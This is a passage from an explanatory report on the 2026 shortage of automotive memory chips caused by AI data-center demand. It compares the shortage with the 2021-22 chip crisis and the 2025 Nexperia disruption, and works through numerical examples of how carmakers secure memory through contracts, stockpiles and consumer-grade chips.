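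Part of each forecast is also still in the future. S&P's includes 2027, and Lesne's later warning that supply could be tighter in 12 to 24 months refers to February 2027 through February 2028. In May, S&P Global still described the shortage as "not a volume crisis yet," but said the stability that came from paying more was fragile.

Phil Amsrud told Noble in February that even a bad outcome should be milder than the pandemic shortage, because it would not leave the whole industry without chips. Carleton Dufoe, who runs the chip distributor NewPower Worldwide, said in December that the market was splitting into companies that could get chips and companies that could not. Dufoe's business benefits from worried buyers, but the Subaru stoppage would fit his description if memory was the cause, since most other automakers kept running.

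### Why carmakers rarely save memory by removing features

Carmakers short of memory could remove features from their cars, a practice called decontenting. S&P Global considers this possible for some features but unlikely to solve the problem on a large scale. Large displays, advanced graphics and AI assistants use the most DRAM in the cockpit, and they are often what attracts buyers to a brand, especially in China.

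Carmakers have even less choice about driver assistance. Since July 2024 the European Union has required automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance in every new car, so a carmaker cannot drop them to save chips. Where the law doesn't require a feature, removing it would save little, make the car less safe and hurt the carmaker's reputation, and it could lower the car's safety rating by a star.

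Automated driving features that the law does not require are easier to cut. But carmakers hope to sell upgrades and subscriptions to owners whose cars already have the necessary computer. If they leave that computer out of a car in 2026, they cannot sell its owner the software in 2028.

Removing a feature saves memory only if the remaining software fits on a smaller chip, because memory chips come in fixed sizes. For example, a hypothetical cockpit system might have 12 gigabytes of DRAM, of which its software uses 10. Removing an AI assistant that needs 3 gigabytes reduces the requirement to 7, so the supplier can use an 8-gigabyte chip. Removing a feature that needs 1 gigabyte reduces it only to 9, so the system still needs the 12-gigabyte chip. Even when a smaller chip is enough, the supplier has to test it and get the carmaker's approval.

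For a carmaker short of memory, the best feature to drop is an optional package with its own computer, since the carmaker already builds the car without it. Charging more for the package can also discourage buyers from choosing it. BYD raised the price of God's Eye B, citing cost, but any buyer who declined it at the higher price also saved BYD some memory.

Some carmakers have redesigned systems to avoid the scarcest chips, 财联社 reported, or replaced many small computers with a few central ones. They had mostly begun this work before the shortage. Central computers reduce the number of microcontrollers in a car but still need a lot of DRAM, so using them would help more in a repeat of the 2021 shortage than in the present one. Reports from 2026 include no clear case of a carmaker removing a feature because it could not get memory.

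### Cheap cars or premium cars first?

S&P Global expects carmakers to change which cars they build sooner than what they install in them. Expensive cars use more DRAM but also earn carmakers more, so if memory becomes scarcer, carmakers would protect production of those models and build fewer entry-level cars, as they did in past shortages. However, analysts who spoke to Noble in February called premium brands and electric-car makers the most vulnerable.

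A carmaker deciding which models to cut should compare what each earns per gigabyte of scarce memory. Suppose it earns $1,500 on a small car with 4 gigabytes of DRAM and $12,000 on a luxury car with 24 gigabytes. The small car earns $375 per gigabyte and the luxury car $500. If the carmaker is 2,400 gigabytes short, it can build 600 fewer small cars and lose $900,000, or build 100 fewer luxury cars and lose $1.2 million. Cutting small cars is better for the carmaker, but it leaves buyers with 500 fewer cars than cutting luxury cars would.

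If the luxury car has 40 gigabytes of memory, it earns only $300 per gigabyte, and the carmaker loses less by building 60 fewer luxury cars instead. S&P's prediction therefore depends on profit per car rising faster than memory per car as cars become more expensive. That seems likely for a traditional luxury car with moderate cockpit electronics, but less likely for a mid-priced electric car with automated driving as standard.

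The calculation also holds only if the two cars can use the same scarce chips. A luxury car designed for LPDDR5 cannot use a small car's LPDDR4, and a cockpit unit approved for one model seldom fits another. In a sudden shortage, a carmaker may have to stop building whichever model needs the missing chip, regardless of how much each car earns. It has more freedom when it plans its orders months ahead.

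The two predictions could both be right because they are partly about different things. S&P described how a company with a full range would divide its memory between models, while the analysts in February compared companies. A large carmaker could cut its small cars, but a brand that sells only premium cars would have to cut those.

There is little evidence yet for either. Subaru's Forester is a mainstream family car, neither a cheap small car nor a luxury one. The company plans to build more high-value models, but Subaru's *Financial Results for FYE 2026 Analyst Briefing Q&A* attributes this to intense competition in the United States and limited factory capacity. In China, the average price of electric and hybrid cars was lower in October than in 2023, although one would expect it to rise if the memory shortage were pushing the whole market toward expensive models.

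### Why more memory per car means more exposure

Tesla and China's electric-car start-ups are exposed to the shortage because they install advanced displays, AI features and automated driving as standard, according to S&P Global. Their cars contain much more DRAM than most, which makes them more sensitive to cuts in chip deliveries and to higher chip prices.

If every carmaker received 10 percent less memory than it needed, each would lack enough for 10 percent of its cars, however much memory each car used. Carmakers whose cars use more memory would have to find more of it elsewhere for each missing car.

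Suppose two companies each build 500,000 cars a year, one with 8 gigabytes of DRAM per car and the other with 64. A 10 percent cut in their DRAM supply leaves the first company 400,000 gigabytes short and the second company 3.2 million gigabytes short. If memory on the open market costs $30 per gigabyte more than under contract, the first company pays an extra $12 million to fill the gap, or $24 per car built. The second pays an extra $96 million, or $192 per car. It also has to find eight times as much memory in a market where large quantities may not be for sale.

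The company with 64 gigabytes per car also has fewer ways to reduce its memory needs, because its central computers run essential functions.

Neither Tesla nor Rivian was reported to have stopped production for lack of memory in 2026, though both were at the top of UBS's list. Their newer processors may have helped, since they use memory that chipmakers plan to keep producing. Electric-car sales had also fallen short of expectations in the United States, where the federal tax credit had ended, and carmakers need less memory when they sell fewer cars than planned. DIGITIMES reported sharper shortages at carmakers in China but did not link them to a stoppage at any particular factory.

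## Comparison with the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022

A chip shortage closed a Subaru factory for three days in the fall of 2026. The same factory had closed for ten working days when it ran short of chips in April 2021, a year when other carmakers were also stopping production. The highest estimate of lost production worldwide that year is more than 10 million cars. The two shortages began differently and involve different chips, so some of what carmakers learned in 2021 is of little use now.

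### How the 2021 shortage developed

When the pandemic closed car factories and showrooms in the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cut their orders. According to The Conversation, direct suppliers such as Bosch and Continental then reduced production, chip companies such as NXP and Infineon lowered their forecasts, and the cuts finally reached TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for many other chip companies.

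A cut in orders can grow at each step of the supply chain, because companies that expect lower sales also want smaller stocks. Suppose a supplier uses 100,000 of a certain chip each month and keeps two months' worth in stock. If car production falls 30 percent, the supplier needs 70,000 chips a month and a stock of 140,000 instead of 200,000. It uses up the extra 60,000 first and orders only 10,000 that month, a cut of 90 percent. When car production returns to its old level, the supplier orders 160,000 chips, 60 percent more than normal, to cover current use and rebuild its stock.

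Meanwhile, people stuck at home were buying laptops and game consoles, and chip factories gave their free capacity to the makers of these products. Then car demand returned much earlier than carmakers had planned. American car production was back at 2019 levels by July 2020, according to the Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022), and started falling again in November as parts ran short.

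That delay is about what one would expect. Phil Amsrud explained in S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) that chips took three to four months from order to shipment before the pandemic. Chips reordered in July would have arrived in October or November even if the factories had kept capacity for carmakers. The factories had not, so carmakers waited behind the electronics companies, and the wait grew to a year or more.

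Several disruptions made the shortage worse. A winter storm in Texas shut several chip factories in February 2021. On March 19, a fire damaged a Japanese factory owned by Renesas, one of the largest makers of car microcontrollers, and the company needed about three months to restore full output. That summer, lockdowns in Malaysia closed plants that package and test chips for cars. Buyers had little stock to cover these gaps. A US Commerce Department survey found that the median chip buyer, carmakers included, held 40 days' worth in 2019 and less than five days' worth in 2021.

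Forecasters misjudged how long the 2021 shortage would last. In July 2021, Krolikowski and Naggert's best guess in the Cleveland Fed's *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices* was that the effects would fade within six to nine months. The third quarter of 2021 turned out to be the worst, and carmakers lost production of another 3 million vehicles in 2022. By October 2022, most industry forecasters surveyed in the Chicago Fed's article did not expect more normal supply until late 2024, but S&P Global Mobility described the shortage as mostly over in July 2023. By then, demand for phones and computers had cooled, some chipmakers had moved capacity to cars, and deliveries had become predictable enough for carmakers to plan around them.

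### Ten working days in Indiana

Subaru stopped production in Indiana from April 19 to April 30, 2021, and lost production of 15,000 vehicles. The factory had already shut between March 25 and April 1, according to Torque News' *A New Subaru Plant Shutdown Affects 15,000 Vehicles Including 2022 Outback* (2021), and Subaru's Yajima plant in Japan was due to stay closed for much of April. The company's American subsidiary blamed "an interruption in the supply of certain parts that use semiconductors." This wording suggests Subaru was waiting for its suppliers to deliver finished parts containing chips, not for the chips themselves.

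A Subaru spokeswoman told Reuters (2021) that the main reason was the continuing worldwide shortage. This is plausible even though the Renesas fire had happened only a month earlier. A chip spends months in production and then some weeks in a supplier's factory, so most of the chips the fire destroyed would have gone into cars built after April.

Subaru did not say which chip was missing, and it could have been any of many. Carol Handwerker, a materials engineer at Purdue University, said that a car needs hundreds of chips (Horton, 2021, *Subaru Of Indiana Automotive Temporarily Halts Production Due To Chip Shortage*).

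### Why cheap chips were the bottleneck

Accounts of the 2021 shortage disagree about which chips were scarcest. S&P Global calls it an analog chip shortage. Analog chips handle continuously varying signals, such as a sensor's voltage, and many regulate power. *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021), a Congressional Research Service report, attributes the shortage largely to the small processors that act as the "brains" of a system, including microcontrollers, though it notes that analog chips and similar types are more numerous in cars. Both accounts are partly right, since S&P Global Mobility lists microcontrollers and analog chips among the scarce parts. It also considers it unusual that nearly all suppliers ran short at once.

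Most of these chips come from older production lines. The Chicago Fed cited an estimate by the consulting firm Roland Berger that an average combustion car contains more than 1,000 chips, 95 percent of which use mature technology. Carmakers like such chips because they have proved reliable. Chipmakers can sell them cheaply because they paid for the equipment long ago, but a new factory can cost over $10 billion, which is hard to recover from parts that sell for a dollar or two.

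Capacity for mature chips was growing by only about 2 percent a year, compared with over 10 percent for chips in general. The number of chips in the average car doubled between 2017 and 2021, growing by about 19 percent a year. Other industries also use mature chips, so these figures do not fully describe supply and demand, but a shortage of some kind was probably coming even without the pandemic.

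The Federal Reserve (2022) pointed out that carmakers were short of chips while the chip industry as a whole was shipping far more than its pre-pandemic trend. Appliance and electronics makers took some of the supply that cars needed. Carmakers also made their shortage worse by building more luxury, hybrid and electric models. A hybrid or electric car needs about twice as many chips as an average one.

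Carmakers could not end the 2021 shortage by paying more for chips, because a full production line can't make more at any price and moving capacity from one customer to another takes months. They could have paid several times the usual price to keep their factories open, since chips made up just 1.3 percent of the American car industry's inputs, according to FXStreet's *US: Implications of the semiconductor shortage on auto production* (2021). TSMC, which made roughly 70 percent of the world's car microcontrollers, planned to raise its output of them by 60 percent in 2021, and carmakers still ran short.

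### What the shortage cost

In 2023, S&P Global Mobility estimated that the chip shortage had reduced 2021 production by more than 9.5 million cars and light trucks, including 3.5 million in the third quarter. In December 2025, S&P's Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S put the 2021 loss at more than 10 million. S&P based the 2023 estimate on carmakers' announcements of stoppages, which it compared with its own estimate of what they had planned to build. If those plans were too optimistic, the estimated loss is too high. Carmakers might also have lost some of those vehicles anyway because they lacked workers or other parts.

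Estimates of lost production from all causes are much larger. The Chicago Fed cites a projection that the world would build over 35 million fewer vehicles from 2020 through 2022 than if output had stayed at its 2019 level. S&P's figure of 12.5 million for 2021 and 2022 is about a third of that.

Factory shutdowns reduced North American production by 2.3 million vehicles in 2021, according to AutoForecast Solutions data used by the Congressional Research Service. The figure is plausible, since the United States alone built just under 9 million light vehicles that year, about 2.2 million fewer than its average in the five years before the pandemic. Not all of that gap was due to chips, however. *Car Markets at the End of the Chip Shortage* (Politano, 2023) put the American shortfall from all pandemic causes at about 4.75 million vehicles between March 2020 and November 2023.

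The best-known dollar figure is a forecast from September 2021, when AlixPartners expected the shortage to cost the industry 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue that year, according to Auto Remarketing's *AlixPartners: Chip shortages hinder vehicle production by 7.7M units* (2021). In May it had expected losses of 3.9 million vehicles and $110 billion. The September forecast works out to about $27,000 per vehicle. If the industry actually lost 9.5 million vehicles, the lost revenue at that rate would be about $260 billion.

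In May 2021, Ford and GM expected the shortage to reduce their earnings by about $1 billion to $2 billion. But with few cars on dealers' lots, carmakers could raise prices, cut incentives and save their chips for the most profitable models, and some made more profit than before on fewer cars. Tito's *When the Chips Went Down*, published by the Federal Reserve in September 2026, examines the lost production.

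### The Nexperia disruption of 2025

The next chip crisis began with a dispute about ownership. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls on the Chinese company Wingtech to subsidiaries such as Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia. China responded in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, where workers package most of the chips the company makes in Europe.

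Nexperia's diodes and transistors cost very little, but a combustion car can contain up to 500 of them and an electric car up to 1,000, according to the economics blog MishTalk. Volkswagen warned its workers that factories might stop, and Honda slowed production. Carmakers could not solve the problem by paying Nexperia more, because China was blocking exports of the finished chips. Other companies make similar parts, but each replacement needed approval. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, which eased the worst of the shortage within weeks, though the dispute within the company continued.

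Production figures give a rough upper limit on the damage in the United States. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) shows that vehicle production fell from an annual rate of 10.71 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 9.73 million in the fourth. That is about 245,000 fewer vehicles in three months. Ford's aluminum shortage accounts for some of the drop, and weaker demand may account for some as well.

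### The three shortages compared

| | 2021 and 2022 | Nexperia, late 2025 | Memory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Carmakers' order cuts, demand for electronics, accidents | Political dispute over one company | Demand from AI data centers |
| Scarce chips | Microcontrollers and analog chips | Diodes, transistors and other simple chips | Mainly DRAM |
| Where cars use them | Almost everywhere | Almost everywhere | Mainly cockpit and driver assistance |
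| Sellers | Many brands, but TSMC made about 70% of car microcontrollers | One | Three companies with 88% of automotive DRAM |
| Did paying more secure supply? | Often not for months | Not from Nexperia while exports were blocked | Mostly, so far |
| Cars not built | 9.5 million to over 10 million in 2021, 3 million in 2022 (S&P) | No reliable worldwide total | Perhaps 4,500, if Subaru lacked memory |
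| Length | About two and a half years | Weeks at its worst | Since late 2025, probably beyond 2027 |

The number of chip sellers is a poor guide to how badly a shortage will hurt carmakers. Many companies sold car microcontrollers in 2021, but TSMC made so many of the chips that switching brands often did not help. Three companies dominate automotive DRAM, which gives them great power over prices, but they have kept most carmakers supplied.

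### Why 2026 has been milder

A car uses far fewer types of DRAM chip than the hundreds of types of chip that were at risk in 2021. Suppose each type has a 0.1 percent chance of being unavailable in a given week, independently of the others. A car that needs 300 types then has a 26 percent chance of lacking at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). If only five types are at risk, the chance is 0.5 percent. The real odds in 2021 were worse for many chips at once, but the example shows why a shortage of a few expensive chips can stop fewer factories than a shortage of hundreds of cheap ones. A purchasing department can also keep track of five parts more easily than hundreds.

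Paying more also does more to secure DRAM than it does to secure older analog chips. S&P Global describes the supply of DRAM as more elastic, and the main reason may be that cars use so little of it. If cars take 3 percent of the world's DRAM, chipmakers can give carmakers 10 percent more by diverting 0.3 percent of total output from other buyers. Carmakers are, by contrast, the largest customers for analog chips. If they take 40 percent of a production line's output, giving them 10 percent more requires another 4 percent of that output, and there may be no other customer who can easily do without it.

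American vehicle production showed no sign of a repeat of the 2021 and 2022 shortage in the first half of 2026. It rose from an annual rate of 10.11 million vehicles in January to 10.96 million in June, according to the Federal Reserve, and was above the 2025 average in both quarters. These figures don't cover the autumn, when suppliers' stocks were lower.

Carmakers' advantage of having few scarce parts may be shrinking. Jean-Marc Chery, the chief executive of STMicroelectronics, said in November that contract chip factories and packaging companies were moving away from the mainstream products that cars use, Claims Journal reported. "We see many bottlenecks," he said. Stellantis had just announced that a lack of electronic components for engine control units had disrupted production of several Fiat models in Italy (Yang, 2026, *Stellantis warns chip shortages could disrupt Fiat production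 in Italy*). Engine control units depend much more on microcontrollers and power chips than on DRAM. If data centers are drawing capacity away from those chips too, carmakers could face a shortage closer to that of 2021 on top of the memory shortage.

### Why it may last longer

In 2021 carmakers competed for chips with makers of phones, computers and appliances, and the shortage eased partly because people bought fewer of those products. It cannot ease in the same way now, because sales of phones and computers are already weak and data centers take the memory that phone and computer makers give up. Carmakers would get similar relief only if AI companies slowed their purchases or memory makers produced enough to satisfy them.

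AI companies can also pay much more than the electronics companies of 2021 could, while carmakers are less able to raise prices. American buyers had government stimulus money in 2021 and accepted record prices. 观察者网 reported in December that the average new car now costs over $50,000 and that inflation and high interest rates have made buyers cautious. Many carmakers sold fewer cars during the earlier shortage but still made healthy profits. This time they are selling about as many cars as they planned but earning less on each.

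Chipmakers are gradually withdrawing older memory such as LPDDR4, so a carmaker that waits for it may find less available each year. This was not a problem in 2021, when chipmakers were still making the scarce microcontrollers, though too few of them, and a carmaker that waited long enough would get its part.

S&P Global considers the memory shortage more structural than cyclical and expects conditions to improve only toward the end of the decade. According to Counterpoint Research, Micron said in June that supply of DDR4 and LPDDR4 for cars would stay constrained "beyond 2027." The 2021 shortage lasted about 32 months, from November 2020 to the middle of 2023. If the current one began in October 2025, it would have to continue past June 2028 to last longer. Both forecasts are uncertain, given the wrong forecasts of 2021 and 2022 and how heavily the outcome depends on AI companies' spending.

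### Which lessons of 2021 still help

The most common advice after 2021 was to keep more chips in stock. Toyota had already done this after the earthquake of 2011, when it asked suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. It kept most of its factories running in early 2021 while competitors closed theirs. These stocks protected its production for about half a year, but in September 2021 it had to cut its planned worldwide production by about 40 percent when Covid outbreaks in Southeast Asia interrupted deliveries of chips and other parts.

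The same stocks would help a carmaker now, but they would not last until the shortage ends. Three months' worth of memory would make up for a 20 percent cut in deliveries for 15 months, or a 40 percent cut for seven and a half. That could be long enough to finish a redesign already under way.

Most carmakers still lack adequate stocks and alternative suppliers, according to 观察者网. Christian Grimmelt of AlixPartners blames the high cost of capital for the low stocks. But the interest on memory alone is bearable. A company that builds a million cars a year with $300 of memory in each would need $75 million to stock three months' worth. At 8 percent interest, that costs $6 million a year, or $6 per car. A fall in prices is the greater risk, since the company would lose $37.5 million if the price of memory halved.

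Building up a stock of chips is much harder once the shortage has begun. A carmaker that wants to add three months' worth within a year has to buy 25 percent more than it uses. If every carmaker tried this, it would hardly affect data centers, but carmakers would be competing with each other for automotive LPDDR4, and those with the least money could end up short. Hoarding made the 2021 shortage worse in much the same way.

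Another lesson was to keep chip orders in place when sales fall. Carmakers that canceled orders in 2020 had to wait behind everyone who had kept theirs, and the same would happen now to a company that reduced its memory orders during a weak quarter. Keeping orders costs little in a mild downturn, but in a deep one the carmaker may have to pay for chips that it cannot use for a year.

The Chicago Fed also found that carmakers were approving several sources for the same chip and reducing the number of different chips they use. A second source is valuable if a fire stops production at the first, but it is less useful in 2026 because all three large memory makers are short for the same reason. Using fewer types of memory does help, since a supplier can then move chips from a slow-selling model to one that needs them.

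Some of the advice from those years now looks mistaken. In 2023 S&P Global Mobility welcomed carmakers' switch from many small control units to a few central computers, because these use more advanced processors and memory, in which chipmakers were investing most. Nine months earlier, the Chicago Fed had warned that carmakers buy only a small share of the advanced chips in such computers and would face pressure from other industries on price and allocation.

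## How carmakers and suppliers secure memory

Carmakers usually leave buying memory to their direct suppliers, but in July 2026 GM and Ford each announced a memory contract with Micron. Huang reported in *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains* (2026) that carmakers were hedging against gaps in supply and rethinking how they buy chips. Carmakers and their suppliers can also stockpile memory or use chips made for phones. Elon Musk wants Tesla to build a chip factory.

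### When a carmaker signs for memory itself

A direct supplier normally buys the memory for the units it makes, and the carmaker may not know how much the supplier has in stock. If the carmaker signs its own contract with the memory maker, the chips still go to the supplier's factory, but the carmaker holds the reservation and can decide which supplier gets them.

A carmaker with its own contract for memory chips can move them between suppliers, as long as it has approved the chips for both suppliers' units. Suppose two suppliers each need 50,000 identical chips a month, one for the carmaker's sedan and the other for its pickup truck. Sedan sales then fall by a fifth, while the pickup supplier receives only 40,000 chips. If each supplier orders its own chips, the sedan supplier has 10,000 left over and the pickup supplier cannot finish 10,000 units. If the carmaker holds the contract, it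 can send the spare chips to the pickup supplier.

In return, the carmaker takes on a risk that used to belong to the supplier. Micron's long-term agreements are "take-or-pay," according to the transcript of its June earnings call, *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). The customer commits to a specific volume and must pay for all of it even if it needs less. A carmaker that reserves 1 million chips a year at $40 each but needs only 800,000 still owes $8 million for the other 200,000.

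GM had already dealt directly with a chip manufacturer in 2023, when it signed an agreement with GlobalFoundries for a "dedicated supply corridor" at a factory in upstate New York, the electric-car site Teslarati reported. GM was reserving factory capacity in that deal, because GlobalFoundries makes chips to other companies' designs, whereas from Micron it is buying a finished product that many other customers also want.

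### Micron's nine car-industry customers

Micron (2026) announced the GM agreement on July 1. It covers low-power DRAM, NOR flash and UFS, the three kinds of memory that a typical cockpit system uses to start and run. Micron did not say whether the DRAM includes LPDDR4, but it linked the agreement to its Virginia factory, which makes older types of memory for long-lived products.

GM called its supply agreement with Micron a proactive move to protect its supply chain, not a response to any disruption (Gomes and Hall, 2026, *Micron, GM sign semiconductor supply agreement for vehicles*). This is consistent with what Mary Barra had told investors early in the year. The agreement did not visibly reduce GM's costs, since the cost forecast Morales reported three weeks later was no lower than the one from April.

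On July 6, Micron (2026) announced an agreement with Ford but did not name the types of memory it covers. Ten days later, Micron (2026) named seven more customers: Qualcomm, which sells main processors, and the direct suppliers Visteon, Harman, Joynext, Denso, Astemo and Hyundai Mobis. Harman signed with Micron even though its owner, Samsung, had the largest share of the automotive memory market in 2025. Harman has warned that uncertain LPDDR4 supplies and rapidly rising prices are adding to vehicle costs and delivery risks, according to Gasgoo's *Rising memory chip prices keep automakers under pressure for another year*.

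Of the four companies that UBS considered most exposed in January, only Visteon is on Micron's list. Aumovio, Tesla and Rivian are not.

Micron did not give a price, a volume or an end date in any of the three announcements. On its June call, it said it had signed 16 agreements: four with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the other nine with "smaller customers from the automotive industry." Micron also named nine companies in July, so it apparently counts GM and Ford among these smaller customers.

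The car agreements generally last three years, while most of the others run for five, through 2030. The largest agreements cap the price of existing products at the market price of the second quarter of 2026. Several smaller ones have a fixed price or follow the market. Micron's account of the terms is more varied than that in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which describes all 16 as five-year contracts with a maximum and a minimum price.

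Micron calculated minimum revenue for 14 of the 16 contracts, which it can do only where a contract sets a price or a minimum, so at least seven of the nine car companies probably have some price terms. This fits Micron's statement that its agreements with the seven July 16 customers bring more certainty about "supply and pricing." But nobody outside the companies knows whether any of the nine has a maximum price, whether they paid deposits, or what Micron owes them if it delivers too little.

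Three years is also a short time to secure memory for a car model. A model in production until the end of 2030 would outlast an agreement signed in 2026, and its owners would need spare parts long after that. The price limits in the largest agreements do not cover new generations of memory, for which Micron expects to negotiate a premium. If the car agreements work the same way, a carmaker that redesigns its computers for newer memory will have to negotiate the price again.

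### Is the price negotiable?

Wu Yongqiao of Bosch said in November, four months after Micron's announcements, that no one could negotiate the price of automotive memory. Bosch is not one of the nine companies, but it could be among Micron's later customers, since Micron had signed 26 agreements by early October, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

Wu's remark and the agreements are compatible if customers can negotiate how much the price may change later but not the starting price. Micron's largest customers accepted the market price of spring 2026, after DRAM had become several times more expensive. They gave deposits and firm orders in exchange for a limit on further increases.

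TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 24 to 36 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. A customer whose limit kept it at the second-quarter price would then pay 19 to 26 percent less than the market price. If some of the nine car companies have such a limit, Wu's "no one" is too strong.

The minimum price could later leave the customer paying more than the market price. For example, a chip that costs $21 to make and sells for $100 has a gross margin of 79 percent, like that of Micron's automotive and embedded unit in the spring. Micron says the minimum prices in its agreements keep its margin well above the best quarter of any past cycle, which Lichtenberg puts in the low 60s. A minimum set at a 65 percent margin would be $60 for this chip. If the market price fell to $40 in 2028, the customer would still pay $60, which is $20 more than a competitor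 without a contract.

### Do contracts add memory or only move it?

Sanjay Mehrotra told investors in June that the agreements make Micron more confident in its spending on factories. This is reasonable, because a customer that has promised to pay a minimum price through 2030 takes on part of the risk of the next bust. By early October, according to Evertiq, customers had made financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, and Micron had raised its planned spending on new capacity.

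But that spending will come too late for most of the car agreements, because it is mainly meant to open new cleanrooms from late 2028. The three-year agreements end in December 2028 if they count from the start of 2026, as the five-year ones do. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a little over 20 percent in both 2027 and 2028, about as fast as in 2026, so the contracts have not yet led it to forecast faster growth. The extra output from Virginia is also poor evidence that the contracts increase supply, because Micron had started production there before it announced any of the car agreements.

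Until the new cleanrooms open, contracts mostly determine who gets the memory. Carmakers as a group can gain if Micron supplies them with chips that would have gone into phones. Otherwise, any extra memory one carmaker secures leaves less for the others.

Suppose a memory maker has 1 million chips a month for cars, and four carmakers want 300,000 each. If it divides the chips equally, each carmaker gets 250,000, or 83 percent of what it needs. If two of them sign contracts for the full 300,000, the other two get 200,000 each, or 67 percent. The same number of cars have memory in both cases, but in the second the two carmakers without contracts bear the whole shortage.

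Small carmakers have even less leverage than the industry as a whole, so they are the most likely to be left without a contract. A company that builds 50,000 cars a year with $300 of memory in each would spend $15 million a year on memory. Micron took in that much about every 40 minutes in the quarter to September 3. Take-or-pay terms are also riskier for a company with only one or two models, because it cannot use the chips elsewhere if a model sells badly.

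A small carmaker's best protection is probably to buy from a direct supplier, such as Visteon or Denso, that has its own memory supply agreement. The carmaker then depends on how the supplier divides its chips, and a supplier that runs short has good reason to serve its biggest customers first. The carmaker can reduce this risk by choosing a cockpit system that the supplier also sells to a large carmaker, so that both use the same approved memory.

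### Stockpiling and panic buying

A company without a contract can still buy more memory than it needs and store it. A stockpile gives the company time, but many companies stockpiling at once can cause a shortage.

Suppose ten suppliers each use 100,000 chips a month, and memory makers produce exactly the 1 million they need. Worried about next year, each supplier orders 150,000. The makers still have only 1 million, so each supplier gets 100,000. That is enough for its needs but a third less than it ordered, so it may order even more the next month.

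If one supplier pays extra and gets its full 150,000, the other nine share the remaining 850,000. Each receives about 94,400, nearly 6 percent less than it uses. Once their stocks run out, some of their customers will have to build fewer cars, even though chipmakers produce as many chips as the whole industry uses.

Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S warned of such an "artificial shortage" in December 2025, and MS Hwang made his remark about panic buying early in 2026. Huang (2026) reports in *Memory suppliers push prices higher as Apple and automakers face tighter supply* that by July, AI-driven stockpiling and advance bookings of capacity had tightened supply for car and consumer-electronics customers. This suggests that other industries' stockpiling, as well as carmakers' own, made memory harder for carmakers to get.

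None of these reports includes quantities. Most carmakers still lacked adequate stocks in December 2026, according to 观察者网, though large-scale panic buying should have left carmakers and suppliers with plenty of chips. Either a few companies did most of the buying or the industry has already used up what it bought. The evidence supports a rush for chips in the winter of 2025 to 2026, but it doesn't show that hoarding explains much of the year's shortage.

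Forecasts of scarcity can encourage another rush to buy. Gasgoo cites predictions that LPDDR4 will go from "expensive but available" in 2026 to "expensive and scarce" in 2027. A supplier that believes this has reason to buy early, and if enough suppliers do, LPDDR4 will become scarce sooner.

Take-or-pay contracts discourage inflated orders, because a customer that asks for 150,000 chips has to pay for 150,000. This may be their most useful effect for the industry as a whole. Their multi-year terms also help, because short-term allocations give buyers good reason to take whatever they can get. Early in 2026, Fusion Worldwide, a chip distributor that profits when buyers are worried, warned of memory makers that committed only to short-term allocations.

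A carmaker that stockpiles LPDDR4 but moves to LPDDR5 sooner than planned may also have to sell its leftover LPDDR4 at whatever price it can get.

### Consumer-grade memory

A supplier that cannot get automotive-grade memory can use chips made for phones or computers in systems that do not affect safety, such as a screen for the rear passengers. These chips may have the same design as the automotive version, but they lack its testing and long-term supply.

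Some carmakers already use consumer chips other than memory. In 2025 Xiaomi put a Qualcomm phone processor in the cockpit of its YU7 SUV and said the complete module had passed an automotive test. Suppliers also use industrial-grade memory in vehicle control units, according to Fusion Worldwide. Carmakers do not advertise the grade of their chips, so it is hard to know how common consumer-grade memory is in cars.

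Using consumer-grade chips does not avoid the shortage. Fusion Worldwide reported that one car-industry buyer faced a 200 percent price increase at the start of 2026 for eMMC, an older packaged form of NAND flash. Samsung stopped taking orders for the phone version of LPDDR4 months before it was due to end the automotive version. Consumer-grade chips are therefore more useful when a buyer needs newer memory or wants to buy from a company whose chips have not passed the automotive tests.

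The main technical risks are heat, cold and age. A phone maker may expect a phone to last four or five years, while a car can be on the road for fifteen. A supplier can reduce these risks by testing samples itself and cooling the unit better, but it cannot wait ten years to see how the chips age.

It is also hard to separate systems that affect safety from those that do not. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 135,000 Model S and Model X cars in the United States because flash memory wore out in the entertainment computer behind the center screen. When it failed, drivers could lose the rear-view camera image and the controls for defrosting the windshield. The memory wore out because it was rewritten repeatedly, not necessarily because of the chip's grade.

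A recall can easily cost more than consumer-grade chips save. Suppose automotive-grade memory costs $40 more per car than consumer-grade memory, and a carmaker needs memory for 100,000 cars. Consumer-grade chips save $4 million, but if they start to fail and the carmaker has to replace every unit at $800, it pays $80 million. The cheaper chips are a bad choice if the chance of such a recall is above 5 percent. If no automotive-grade chips are available, the carmaker has to weigh the risk of a recall against the profit on cars it could not otherwise build.

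### Tesla's proposed chip factory

Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that the company might need its own giant chip factory, a "TeraFab." On an earnings call in January, he said Tesla would have to build it, and that it would make processors and memory and package them in the United States. The factory was still a proposal when Jalopnik reported these remarks in February 2026, and the quotes included no site, budget or opening date.

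The factory was meant for the constraint Musk expected in 2029 or 2030, not for the 2026 shortage. Tesla would also have to learn to make DRAM, which is difficult even for experienced manufacturers, or find a partner that already can.

Tesla's cars alone would not justify a memory factory. The company sells about 1.6 million cars a year. If each had 64 gigabytes of DRAM and a wafer yielded 4,000 gigabytes, Tesla would need about 2,100 wafers a month, while a large memory factory can process around 100,000. The other 98 percent would have to go into Tesla's robots and AI computers or to outside customers, so the plan depends much more on Musk's AI business than on cars. Building a memory factory makes little sense for an ordinary carmaker, which has no such use for the chips.

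BYD has bought a stake in the Chinese memory maker CXMT, whose chips are already in some of BYD's production cars, according to Counterpoint Research. A stake costs far less than a factory, but BYD still has to compete with CXMT's other customers for chips unless the stake comes with a supply contract.

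## When more memory could reach carmakers

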